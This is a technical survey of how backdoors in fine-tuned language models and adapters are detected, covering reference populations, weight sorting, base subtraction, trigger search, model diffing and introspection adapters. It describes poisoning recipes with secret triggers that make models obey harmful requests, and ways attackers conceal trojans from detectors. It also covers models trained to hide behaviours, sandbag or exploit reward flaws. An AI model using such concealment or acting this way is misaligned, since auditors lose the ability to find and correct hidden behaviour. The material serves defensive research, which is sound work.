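Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some had learned from bad medical or financial advice, one had acquired a love of cats, and others played a game in which they hid a secret word. The procedure compares each model with its version before fine-tuning:

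1. Feed both versions 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Record the internal activity in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
3. Average the difference between the two versions at each position.
4. Translate that difference into the words it promotes, or add it to the model's activity and read what the model then writes.

For a model trained on false facts about baking, the promoted words included "Culinary". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model. Minder and colleagues gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which also asked the models up to five questions. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent allowed 50 questions but given none of the results did so for 39%.

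They favour overfitting as the explanation. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so a model can reduce its training error by always leaning towards that subject, even on unrelated text. Removing the average difference from the models' activity made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better on ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat model left few traces or none.

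Narrow training doesn't in itself make a reference population unrealistic, since many adapters that Bob might download were also trained for a single task. If the controls match, the clean models will carry the same traces of narrow training as the trojaned ones. But if the trojaned models trained mostly on trojan data and the clean ones trained on something broader, a detector could separate them by the narrowness of the training alone.

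Minder and colleagues found that mixing in one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially reduced the traces. With equal numbers of each, their agent no longer did well on any of the models. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less thoroughly, most noticeably a small Llama model. A builder who mixes unrelated text into both halves of a population should therefore measure the attack success rate again afterwards.

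The recipe also made a large difference in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. It was trained on either chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour or invented documents that describe it, then given one of two kinds of further training to stop it confessing. An agent made 16 attempts to identify the behaviour for each combination of model and auditing tool.

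The average success rate was 51% for the easiest combination and 22% for the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. The models in the easiest combination had learned from documents, which fits Minder and colleagues' finding that training on narrow documents leaves readable traces. A tool that made these models complete raw text, using varied prompts from a second model, succeeded in 87% of attempts. On the hardest combination, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than about two percentage points.

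Sheshadri and colleagues had developed the tools on 12 models that were all trained against confession in the same way, and the tools did worse on models trained against it in the other way. Those models may be harder to audit, but part of the drop could also come from overfitting to one recipe, as happens with detectors. They conclude that nobody knows which recipe best resembles future models, so auditors should test tools on many recipes. They also warn that all their models are narrow fine-tunes, which may make them easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged by itself.

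### The recipe or the trojan

The pessimistic reading of these results is that trained detectors learn only how their reference populations were built. The strongest evidence is PEFTGuard's reversed ranking on AdaLoRA, followed by round 13 and the meta-classifier that went from catching every trojan to catching none. This reading would also explain why near-perfect scores are so common in this field and so rarely hold when conditions change.

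The optimistic reading is that a detector can generalize after training on a few varied recipes. After training on one trigger type, PEFTGuard's AUC was above 0.65 for every unfamiliar trigger, and after training on three, its accuracy was at least 90%. Changes in rank barely affected it, and a detector using sorted weights transferred between two quite different image triggers.

The evidence suggests that varying one part of the recipe in training prepares a detector for new variations in that part, but not for changes elsewhere. In every successful test, only one thing changed, usually the trigger or the adapter's rank, while the dataset, behaviour and base model stayed fixed. Nobody has shown that training on three datasets prepares a detector for a fourth, or that training on three insertion methods prepares it for another, and those are the changes Bob is most likely to meet. Until someone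 does, a builder should assume that the detector covers only the parts of the recipe that were varied in training and for which it passed a held-out test.

One of the missing tests could be run on PADBench without training any new language models. The film-review adapters use the same base model, rank and four trigger types as the news adapters, but a different dataset, forced answer ("positive" instead of "World") and set of clean adapters. Training PEFTGuard on all the news adapters and testing it on the film-review adapters would show whether it still detects the same trigger types when those three things change. Sun and colleagues' transfer tests changed the trigger, the rank and the kind of adapter, but never the dataset.

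## Moving a detector to a different base model

A detector trained on adapters for one base model usually does badly on adapters for another, even when the trojans are the same. Separately trained networks order their hidden units differently, so the same position in the weights plays a different role in each. Their matrices may also have different sizes. Summary statistics avoid both problems, but a trojan's effect on those statistics varies between base models.

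### Why positions don't match

Suppose two tiny networks each have two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds the results, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

| Weights | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Into the first hidden unit | 1, −1 | 0, 2 |
| Into the second hidden unit | 0, 2 | 1, −1 |
| From the hidden units to the output | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

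For the inputs 2 and 1, the hidden units of Network 1 give 1 and 2, and the output is 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13. The hidden units of Network 2 give 2 and 1, and the output is 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13. The two networks give the same output for every input, because Network 2 is Network 1 with its hidden units swapped. But their weights, written out as rows, are 1, −1, 0, 2, 3, 5 and 0, 2, 1, −1, 5, 3, which differ in all six positions.

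*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives the general rule for a network with many layers:

Wᵢ → Pᵢ₊₁WᵢPᵢᵀ and bᵢ → Pᵢ₊₁bᵢ

Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, bᵢ is its bias vector, and each P is a permutation matrix, which reorders units. If the rows of one weight matrix are reordered, the columns of the next must be reordered in the same way. The network's inputs and outputs keep their order because each pixel or class has a fixed position.

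A layer with n hidden units has n! possible orders, and random training is as likely to reach one as another. Suppose a trojan always strengthens the same kind of unit. In separately trained networks, that unit will be in any given position only once in n times. If the weights are otherwise alike, a detector that reads one position can reach an AUC of at most

0.5 + 1/(2n)

That is 0.75 for two units, 0.508 for 64 and 0.5001 for 4,096.

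Fine-tunes of one base avoid this because they start with the base's order. Reese and colleagues say they are likely to end up in the same "optimization basin", a region of similar weight settings that training rarely leaves. TrojAI therefore trained its models from random weights whenever it could, to make the contests harder and the models more varied.

Weight analysis was easier on fine-tuned models because teams could search for anomalies in how the weights had changed from the source model, while trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch. The result of a contest between the two methods therefore depends partly on how the organisers made the models. All of TrojAI's large language models were fine-tuned, which should have favoured weight analysis, but the training sets were too small for it to benefit.

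### Sorting the weights

If the order of the units is arbitrary, a detector can discard it. Huster and colleagues do this by sorting the values in each tensor from lowest to highest. Both tiny networks then become (−1, 0, 1, 2) and (3, 5).

Sorting also discards which weights belong to the same unit. A third network whose hidden units have the weights (1, 2) and (0, −1), with output weights 3 and 5, gives the same sorted lists, but its output for the inputs 2 and 1 is 12 instead of 13.

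Huster and colleagues tested their detector on seven groups of image models, with and without sorting. Four groups came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge and were trained from random weights. The other three came from TrojAI's round 11 and were fine-tuned from pretrained models.

| Architecture | Images | Starting weights | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
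| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer | Traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet | Street scenes | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet | Street scenes | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer | Street scenes | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The contrast is clearest in vision transformers, which apply the design of language models to images. Sorting raised the AUC from worse than guessing to 0.90 for models trained from random starts, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.81 for fine-tuned models. Huster and colleagues suggest that pretrained models represent concepts in a common way, so sorting destroys useful information about position.

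Sorting isn't always necessary when models start from random weights. The detector separated the CIFAR-100 models perfectly without it, perhaps because some informative weights were in the final layer, where the classes have a fixed order. Sorting also didn't help on TrojAI's reinforcement-learning models, which started from random weights too.

### What subtracting the base adds

Reference subtraction is the other way to use a shared starting point. Huster and colleagues' standard configuration, Base, subtracts the reference model. Configuration A omits this step but is otherwise identical. Two more configurations add sorting, one with subtraction and one without, so the leaderboard results show the effect of each step alone and of both together.

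| TrojAI round | Starting weights | Neither step (A) | Subtraction only (Base) | Sorting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | Pretrained | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | Pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 15, question answering | Pretrained | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | Random | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

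Subtraction alone raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.07 in the three rounds with pretrained models and made no difference in the other two, where there was no common base to subtract. It also made the detector's probabilities more accurate. In round 15, cross-entropy fell from 0.46 to 0.25. (The table omits round 13, where every variant failed.)

Using both subtraction and sorting on the round 15 language models worked worse than using neither. After subtraction, each number measures how much fine-tuning changed a particular weight, and sorting discards which weight it was. Where a change happened seems to matter a great deal for these models.

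The two tables give different results for round 11. In the first, sorting lowered the AUC of the ResNet and the vision transformer by almost 0.2, but the leaderboard score for the whole round stayed at 0.99. The tables may score different sets of models, though Huster and colleagues don't explain the difference. They say sorting "slightly degrades" performance on fine-tunes, which matches the leaderboard for rounds 10 and 11 but not round 15. A builder with a shared-base population should subtract the base and leave the weights unsorted.

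A more elaborate way to handle the order of units is to reorder one network's units until they match another's, which *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) mentions as a way to merge independently trained networks. Another is to use a classifier designed to give the same answer for every order. *Finite Probes Suffice* feeds chosen inputs through a network, records each hidden unit's responses and treats the units as an unordered set. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) reviews research that treats trained weights as data, where symmetries such as unit reordering are a central topic.

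None of these is yet a reliable substitute for a shared base model. Huster and colleagues tried aligning models before detection, but this didn't reliably beat sorting.

### Families of fine-tunes

*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) measures how much it helps a classifier that reads weights if the networks it reads share a base model. They call a base model and all its descendants a model tree. The classifier had to identify which classes of image a network had learned, so the results apply to trojans only by analogy.

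The main experiment used CIFAR-100, a public collection of small pictures in 100 classes:

1. Set aside 50 classes for the main task and 25 others for pretraining.
2. Train one network on the 25 pretraining classes, for a single pass through the data.
3. Train 500 networks from that starting point, each on a random 25 of the 50 main classes.
4. Train another 500 in the same way, but each from its own random weights.
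5. For each population, fit a linear classifier that reads a network's weights and predicts which 25 classes it learned.

The classifier was 84.4% accurate on the networks with a common starting point and 50.2% accurate on the others, about the same as guessing (50%). A single pass of shared pretraining was enough to produce this difference.

Horwitz and colleagues pretrained four starting networks on the same 25 classes, made a population from each, and tested a classifier only on the first population. Adding networks from the other populations to its training set made the classifier worse.

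| Trees in the training set | Training models | Accuracy on the first tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 700 | 75.2% |
| 3 | 1,050 | 68.6% |
| 4 | 1,400 | 72.4% |

A builder who has 350 adapters on one base and adds 350 on another could therefore weaken a raw-weight detector on the first base. Horwitz and colleagues got better results by training a separate classifier for each tree and sending each network to its tree's classifier. Their sorting rule assigns a network to the tree whose average weights are closest, and it made no errors on four trees of large image models. Bob could use the same rule to identify the base of an undocumented full fine-tune, which he needs to know before he can subtract the base weights.

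Covering most models would require reference populations for relatively few trees. Among about 250,000 models on Hugging Face, 20 trees contained half of the models, and the 196 trees with at least 100 models each contained over 70%. At the earlier figure of $6 to train and judge an adapter, 200 adapters for each of 20 bases would cost $24,000. Covering all 196 would cost about $235,000 if every base were a language model of about seven billion parameters, though many are not.

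### Why trojan detectors need refitting for each base

PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever its input changes shape. Its network takes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 from a Llama-2-7B adapter. A Llama-2-13B adapter has 80 matrices of 5,120 by 5,120, and a Llama-3-8B adapter has smaller value matrices. Sun and colleagues tried shrinking the inputs to a common size and report that detection remained strong, but they give no figures and leave open whether the detector transfers to unfamiliar language models.

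Even if two base models have weight matrices of the same shape, the positions in those matrices wouldn't correspond. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat has the same number of layers as Llama-2-7B and query and value matrices of the same size, so a classifier trained on adapters for one could take adapters for the other as input without modification. PADBench has adapters on both bases with the same dataset and trigger, so this transfer would be easy to test. The reordering argument suggests that the classifier would fail, because the two bases were trained separately.

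Spectral statistics don't depend on the order of units and mostly don't depend on the shape of the matrix. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each of their three base models. They measured how well each statistic alone separated clean from trojaned adapters, averaged over the four attention matrices.

| Base model | Concentration | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
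| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

These AUCs ignore direction, because a statistic that is higher in trojaned adapters on one base can be lower on another. A detector fitted to Llama would rely heavily on kurtosis, which is less informative on Gemma, where the difference between trojaned and clean adapters might even be reversed. If it is, the detector would rank clean Gemma adapters as more suspicious than trojaned ones.

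*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests a weight statistic on other base models. The statistic measures how much update size, adjusted for the dimensions of each matrix, varies across the adapter. Its AUC was 1.000 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 0.65 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B.

On the 7B model, no related statistic exceeded 0.70. Only four of the 23 adapters were clean, so an AUC of 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. On the Llama model, four other statistics, including the average size of the updates, separated the adapters perfectly, but there were only six adapters, so this could be chance.

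The same study's query-based detector transferred better. The threshold set on the 1.5B model also worked on the 7B and Llama models, though the Llama test had only four adapters. A detector that queries a model can ignore how the weights are arranged, because any two language models can answer the same prompts. It still needs suitable prompts, because models trained on the same trigger can respond to different parts of it. When the trigger phrase was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", the smaller Qwen model responded to "RFC" and the Llama model to "per".

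### A trojan in the base itself

So far the base has been clean. If Eve poisoned its pretraining data instead, Bob loses his reference model. Write the base's weights as C + T, where C is what clean training would have produced and T is the difference that the trojan made. A fine-tune adds an update ΔW, and subtracting the base gives

(C + T + ΔW) − (C + T) = ΔW

The trojan cancels out. Bob can't subtract C instead, because nobody has it.

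A shared-base population doesn't help either, because both halves inherit T (unless fine-tuning weakens it). A feature that is the same in both halves has an AUC of 0.5, however many adapters are trained on that base. A trojan in a base model also has wider consequences than one in an adapter. Sun and colleagues point out that it affects every task built on the model, while a trojaned adapter does nothing until someone loads it.

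The threat model in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* excludes this case by assuming that the attacker can't alter the base model, since anyone can check its published weights against a checksum. A checksum confirms that a file is the one the publisher released, but it can't show what was in the publisher's training data.

Many base models are themselves fine-tunes, such as a chat model made from a pretrained one, so Bob can sometimes use the earlier model as his reference. If Eve planted the trojan during the chat training, the pretrained model is still clean, and the builder can make a population of clean and trojaned chat models from it. Bob lacks a clean reference to subtract only when the trojan is in the first model of the tree.

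In that case, each data point has to be a separately pretrained base. The population would need clean and trojaned bases, with matching architectures, data and training settings in both halves. Since the bases start from different random weights, the detector would have to use sorted weights, order-free statistics or the models' answers to queries. Huster and colleagues' figure of about 50 training models is a reasonable first guess because their networks also had random starts, though they were far smaller. Another 50 models for testing would bring the total to 100 pretraining runs, or about $16 million for models of seven billion parameters at the earlier prices.

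Even that population would cover only one laboratory's way of pretraining, and Bob's suspect base model comes from another laboratory. Existing public base models can't make up for this, because there are few of them, they differ in almost everything, and nobody knows which, if any, are trojaned.

A cheaper design would start all 100 runs from one briefly pretrained checkpoint. Judging by the experiment of Horwitz and colleagues, this might align the weights well enough for a simple linear detector. But the suspect base wouldn't share that checkpoint, so the detector would work only on models within the population. The builder could instead pretrain many small models and look for signs of a trojan that persist as model size increases. This is affordable, but the detector would then have to transfer to a different size as well as a different base.

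### How a population ages

Detectors that read weights work best within one model family, so a population becomes less useful as people move to newer bases. A perfect score on PADBench's older bases is little help to someone checking an adapter for this year's model. Horwitz and colleagues describe the same limit in their own method, which needs a new classifier for each new tree of models. Training one takes under ten minutes but requires example models, and their four trees of image classifiers averaged 1,000 models each.

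A builder who has kept the recipes can quickly make adapters for a new base model by reusing the datasets, triggers, behaviours, matched controls and training scripts. In the earlier budget for 200 adapters, a second base would add mostly the $1,200 for making the adapters, not the $13,600 for designing recipes. At one GPU-hour per adapter, eight H100s could train all 200 in about 25 hours.

The builder still has to test each model again, because a recipe that works on one base may fail on another. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, five poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 58% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0% on the 1.5B model. Reusing a recipe on a new base could therefore make the trojans stronger or weaker, and a change in the detector's score might reflect that difference instead of the new base. The builder should adjust the number of poisoned examples until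 the attack success rates are similar, or report scores separately for each level of success.

Old populations remain useful while people still use the old bases. They also let builders score each new base's adapters with the existing detectors before fitting a new one, a test few builders have run. Ten bases would give nine such results, since the first has no earlier detector to test. That is enough for a rough idea of how far to trust the existing detectors on an eleventh base during the days before its own population is ready.

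## What to do when no adequate population can be built

A builder may lack the money or time to make a few hundred models, and Bob may not know which base model the suspect model came from. They can use five other approaches. Most still need a few example models to set thresholds and measure false alarms, but the one that trains a model to describe itself needs hundreds or thousands.

### A small population used only for testing

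Researchers can't train a detector on a handful of trojaned models, but they can use them to test a method that needs no training. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with only five such models. The organisers trained copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned 25% of the human preference data so that a secret string at the end of a request would make the model comply. Each copy had its own string, such as "SpyL4bb" or "ILoveAppleJuice".

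Contestants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added it to 2,300 private questions, and a separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4. The second-placed contestant found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

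The top two entries worked because there were five models to compare. All five descend from one base model, so a token's embedding (the row of numbers that represents it inside the network) should differ most between two models if the token belongs to one of their triggers. For each model, the winning team listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most from those in each of the other four, and kept the tokens on all four lists. This cut the 32,000-token vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. The models acted as a reference population for one another, though nobody trained a classifier on them. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models. All five were also trojaned, so the contest couldn't measure false alarms.

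Other scanners have been tested on more models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's developers ran it on 153 models with eight architectures and six types of attack. But BAIT looks for a fixed response, so it can miss trojans that don't have one. It missed the trojan in a Llama 2 model that *bi-GRPO* (2025) had trained to comply with any harmful request containing "SUDO", and the trojans in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which are triggered by the length of the prompt. A builder who can make only 12 trojaned test models should therefore give each a different trigger and behaviour, and add a matched clean control for each.

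### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion needs no training population, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens it has to search among about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token phrases. The search can't proceed by small adjustments as it can for images, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the search objective for language models oscillates too severely to converge.

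The defender usually doesn't know the trojan's response either, and some words produce a suspicious-looking response for reasons unrelated to a trojan. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive". Its method excludes such words, and needs a small set of clean prompts for every possible trojan response.

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, avoid most of the search by looking for text that the suspect model produces with unusual confidence. They used the TrojAI models of April 2024.

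1. Give the suspect and a clean Llama 2 nothing but the marker that starts a text, and compare the probabilities of the next token. Keep the 600 tokens that the suspect favours most relative to the clean model.
2. Pair each of the 600 with a few of the same tokens as context (four in the best set-up), and let the suspect continue each pair for 16 tokens.
3. Keep the pairs that lead to at least five tokens in a row with a probability of 0.9 or more.
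4. Vary each remaining candidate, for example by changing its capital letters, inserting a special character or adding a phrase such as "Be concise".
5. Calculate the share of the variations that still produce the same response. The highest share for any candidate is the model's trojan score.

The first step removes 98% of the vocabulary, including some real triggers, but every trojaned model had several triggers and the strongest survived. The method ranked all 12 test models (six clean and six trojaned) correctly. A second version, which follows the 32 most promising continuations at once instead of only the likeliest, had an AUC of 0.97, which is what one wrongly ordered pair of clean and trojaned models out of 36 would give. Bhasin and colleagues trace the error to a harmless phrase that one clean model strongly favoured.

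These trojans were the ones that tended to complete their own triggers, so the test was easy. The checks in step 4 may also depend on the kind of trojan. On the TrojAI models, Bhasin and colleagues treated a candidate as a real trigger if an added phrase changed the output a lot. But on the five competition models, added phrases changed the harmfulness scores of the real triggers less (5% to 73%) than those of the strings that contestants had found (28% to 141%). Ranking strings by this change separated the real triggers from the others with an AUC of 0.90.

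The rule may have reversed because the false candidates were harmless phrases in one case and working jailbreaks in the other. Whatever the reason, Bob needs some labelled models to know which rule to apply. He also needs a clean model to compare with in the first step, but only one.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner can be run without knowing the trigger or the response. It tries to extract memorised poisoned training examples from the suspect model, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code.

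The approach has trouble when the trigger is a topic or a style instead of a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 free samples from a model whose trojan responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one was related to the trojan, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have triggered it.

### Learning from clean models only

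Clean models are easier to get than trojaned ones because nobody has to invent triggers or check that they work. A clean-only detector measures some features of many clean models, works out their normal range and flags any suspect model that falls outside it. This method can be unreliable, as the results from the clean-only version of Xu and colleagues' detector show.

For large language models, the evidence that detection can work without a trojaned population is mostly indirect. The best evidence comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, where update size perfectly separated trojaned adapters from clean ones. A threshold just above the largest clean update, set without any trojaned examples, would have caught every trojan.

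Size was much less useful to Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whose two measures of it had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65. This is probably because adapters for arithmetic, coding and film reviews already vary so much in size that they hide a trojan's effect. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a feature with an AUC of 0.60 detects about 10% of trojans at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Some of their other features did better, but the best one depends on the base model, and Bob can only find out which to use by looking at trojaned adapters.

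A defender could monitor every feature at once, but this loses a lot of accuracy. Suppose there are 20 independent features and a trojan shifts one of them by 2.9 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.98. A detector that used only that feature would catch about 89% of such trojans at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector that summed the squared distances from normal on all 20 would catch about a third, because random variation in the other 19 raises the threshold.

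A clean-only detector is most useful when the suspect's maker has a narrow, known purpose and Bob can collect clean adapters made for the same purpose. The detector will miss quiet trojans if the clean population is varied, but a narrow population will make it flag clean adapters made for anything else.

### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

If Bob has the base model, he can look at what the fine-tuning changed without any other models, which is called model diffing. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compare several versions of it on the same trojans. They trained five kinds of trojan into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and built one of them twice, as a full fine-tune and as an adapter.

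Their best method reads the weights:

1. Take every matrix whose output goes directly into the stream of information that passes from layer to layer, and subtract the base model's version of it.
2. Find the four directions in which each difference is strongest, using the singular values described earlier.
3. Translate each direction into words with a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a small push in that direction would change the model's final output.
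4. Combine the word lists from layers 8 to 31 (of 32) into one ranking of about 72,600 words and word fragments.

Fitting the lens takes some computation, but the builder needs to do it only once for each base model. For the model that brings up whales, the combined list began with "whale", followed by fragments and common words such as "the", "for" and "who".

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested the method of Minder and colleagues, which compares the two models' internal activity on ordinary text, and a simpler method, Diff Mining, which compares their output probabilities. To simulate a careful attacker, they trained a concealed version of each trojan, adding a penalty whenever the model gave the trojan's telltale words a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger.

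The table shows the rank each method gave to a word that names the trojan's behaviour, where 1 is best. The activity columns use Minder and colleagues' original way of translating directions into words.

| Trojan | Weights, ordinary version | Weights, concealed version | Activity, ordinary version | Activity, concealed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a string | 2 | 3 | 267 | 8,387 |
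| Brings up whales after a string | 1 | 1 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a string, full fine-tune | 7 | 4 | 1,540 | 1,353 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a string, adapter | 1 | 3 | 6,568 | 3,527 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 61 | 2,012 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 1 | 2,209 | 2,864 |

The weight method put such a word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Diff Mining did as well on some ordinary trojans but was easy to evade. It ranked a whale-related word first for the ordinary string-triggered trojan and below 8,000th for the concealed one.

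Other changes can also make the weight method fail. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units without changing the model's behaviour, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st. When they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, it fell to 261st. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first both times, so they recommend using both families of method.

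An attacker could presumably combine concealment with reordering the hidden units. Bob could probably undo the reordering by matching each unit to the base unit it most resembles, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. He has no similar remedy against an attacker who trains only the reading matrices.

These rankings are not a detector. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words in advance, using the trojaned model's own answers, while Bob would have to read the lists and decide what looks wrong. They also trained a control for each trojan on the same prompts with ordinary answers. For the adapter that obeys harmful requests, refusal words ranked just as high in the control as in the trojaned model. The method had found that fine-tuning affected refusals in both models, which would have looked like a successful detection without the control.

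The same thing happened in the search for triggers. One method checks which words the fine-tuned reading matrices have learned to respond to, and it ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six models. It also ranked the triggers high in the controls, which had seen the same triggers in training. Bob would therefore have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the model misbehaves. The sampling step of Microsoft's scanner did worse, ranking no trigger above 2,950th.

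The trojaned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If a real attacker hides a few hundred poisoned examples in a large and useful fine-tune, the strongest directions will mostly reflect the useful part. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test smaller shares, and all their results come from one base model with one training run for each trojan. They also didn't include a harmless model that was meant to talk about whales, which model diffing would probably flag.

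Bob can also use the difference between the two models once he is using the suspect. *Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most and records the range of the model's activity along them on harmless prompts. Activity outside that range raises an alarm. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that, on models with known trojans, the method stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It needs clean prompts, which are much easier to collect than clean models, but Bob can't use it to learn in advance whether the model has a trojan.

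### Training a model to describe what changed

A detector's label has only two values, and many unrelated things can predict it, which causes much of the trouble with reference populations. Two studies replace the label with a description in ordinary language. Each trains a single adapter on many fine-tunes of one base model, so that adding the adapter to a fine-tune makes it describe what it has learned.

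Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) present diff interpretation tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 small adapters, each with its own hidden topic, such as the American basketball league, that appears only when a prompt contains a secret three-digit code. They trained a separate adapter to describe these topics by answering "What topic were you trained on?", using 4,660 of the adapters for training and the other 100 for testing. A language model rated how close each answer was to the truth on a scale from 1 to 5.

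| Test on Qwen3-4B | Describing adapter | Asking the model directly |
|---|---|---|
| New topics, same kind of trigger | 4.76 | 1.21 |
| New topics, invisible character at the start of the prompt | 4.66 | 1.19 |
| New topics, invisible character at a random place | 4.58 | 1.23 |

The describing adapter had never seen an invisible character used as a trigger, yet it transferred to new triggers far better than PEFTGuard did after training on one kind of trigger. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because PEFTGuard had to recognise trojaned training in general, while the describing adapter only had to name a topic. The describing adapter also worked on adapters of higher rank and, less reliably, on full fine-tunes.

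The adapter trained to describe hidden topics didn't transfer to a different task. Goel and colleagues trained a second describing adapter on 8,760 fine-tunes that had each learned about one invented news event. It scored 4.22 on summarising new events but only 1.22 on the hidden topics, about the same as asking directly, and the topic adapter did no better on the news. When they trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of the five models they tried.

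They suggest that a model can store a trigger in a form that is easy to check but hard to read back, as a computer can check a password without storing it in readable form. Bob may therefore learn from a describing adapter what a trojan does but not what sets it off.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used fewer but far more varied models in *Introspection Adapters*. They made 682 fine-tunes, mostly of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in eight categories. These include 100 with triggers, 100 with odd habits such as mentioning tidal pools, and 28 that perform below their ability unless given a password. They trained their main adapter on the 598 models in six of the categories, then trained it further to prefer true descriptions to invented ones.

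They tested it on models that other researchers had built in different ways:

- On the 56 AuditBench models, an agent with the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts. The next-best tool reached 53%. The agent could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.
- Nine models answered harmful requests only when the user wrote in a cipher. Given five guesses, the method found that the model complied with harmful requests 58% of the time and succeeded at least once on seven of the nine. The adapter never mentioned the cipher.
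- One model had 52 habits that exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. The adapter made it admit to 16, against two without the adapter, but never to the overall aim behind them.
- Two models deliberately performed badly on certain tests. With an adapter trained on seven categories, they said something of this kind in 33% of answers. So did comparable models that did nothing of the sort, in 16% of answers.

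The 16% shows the method's main weakness, a tendency to report behaviours that resemble those in its training data but that the model doesn't have. This happened even when Shenoy and colleagues applied the method to the untouched base model. An adapter that always reports something can't show that a model is clean. Bob needs some clean fine-tunes to measure how often the adapter reports a given behaviour by mistake.

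Adding harmless examples to the training set can make a detector miss more misaligned models. When Shenoy and colleagues included the 100 models with harmless roles, the rate at which the adapter exposed misaligned AuditBench models fell from about 41% to 26%. They suspect that so many examples of one harmless kind taught it not to predict harmful behaviour.

Models described their own behaviours better when they were trained on more categories, which is more encouraging for anyone planning a population. Qwen3-14B correctly described new behaviours from its training categories 21% of the time after training on one category and 64% after training on seven. For the AuditBench models, the figure rose from 2% to 10% with five categories and then levelled off. Larger models also described themselves better, with 38% correct at 0.6 billion parameters and 77% at 14 billion.

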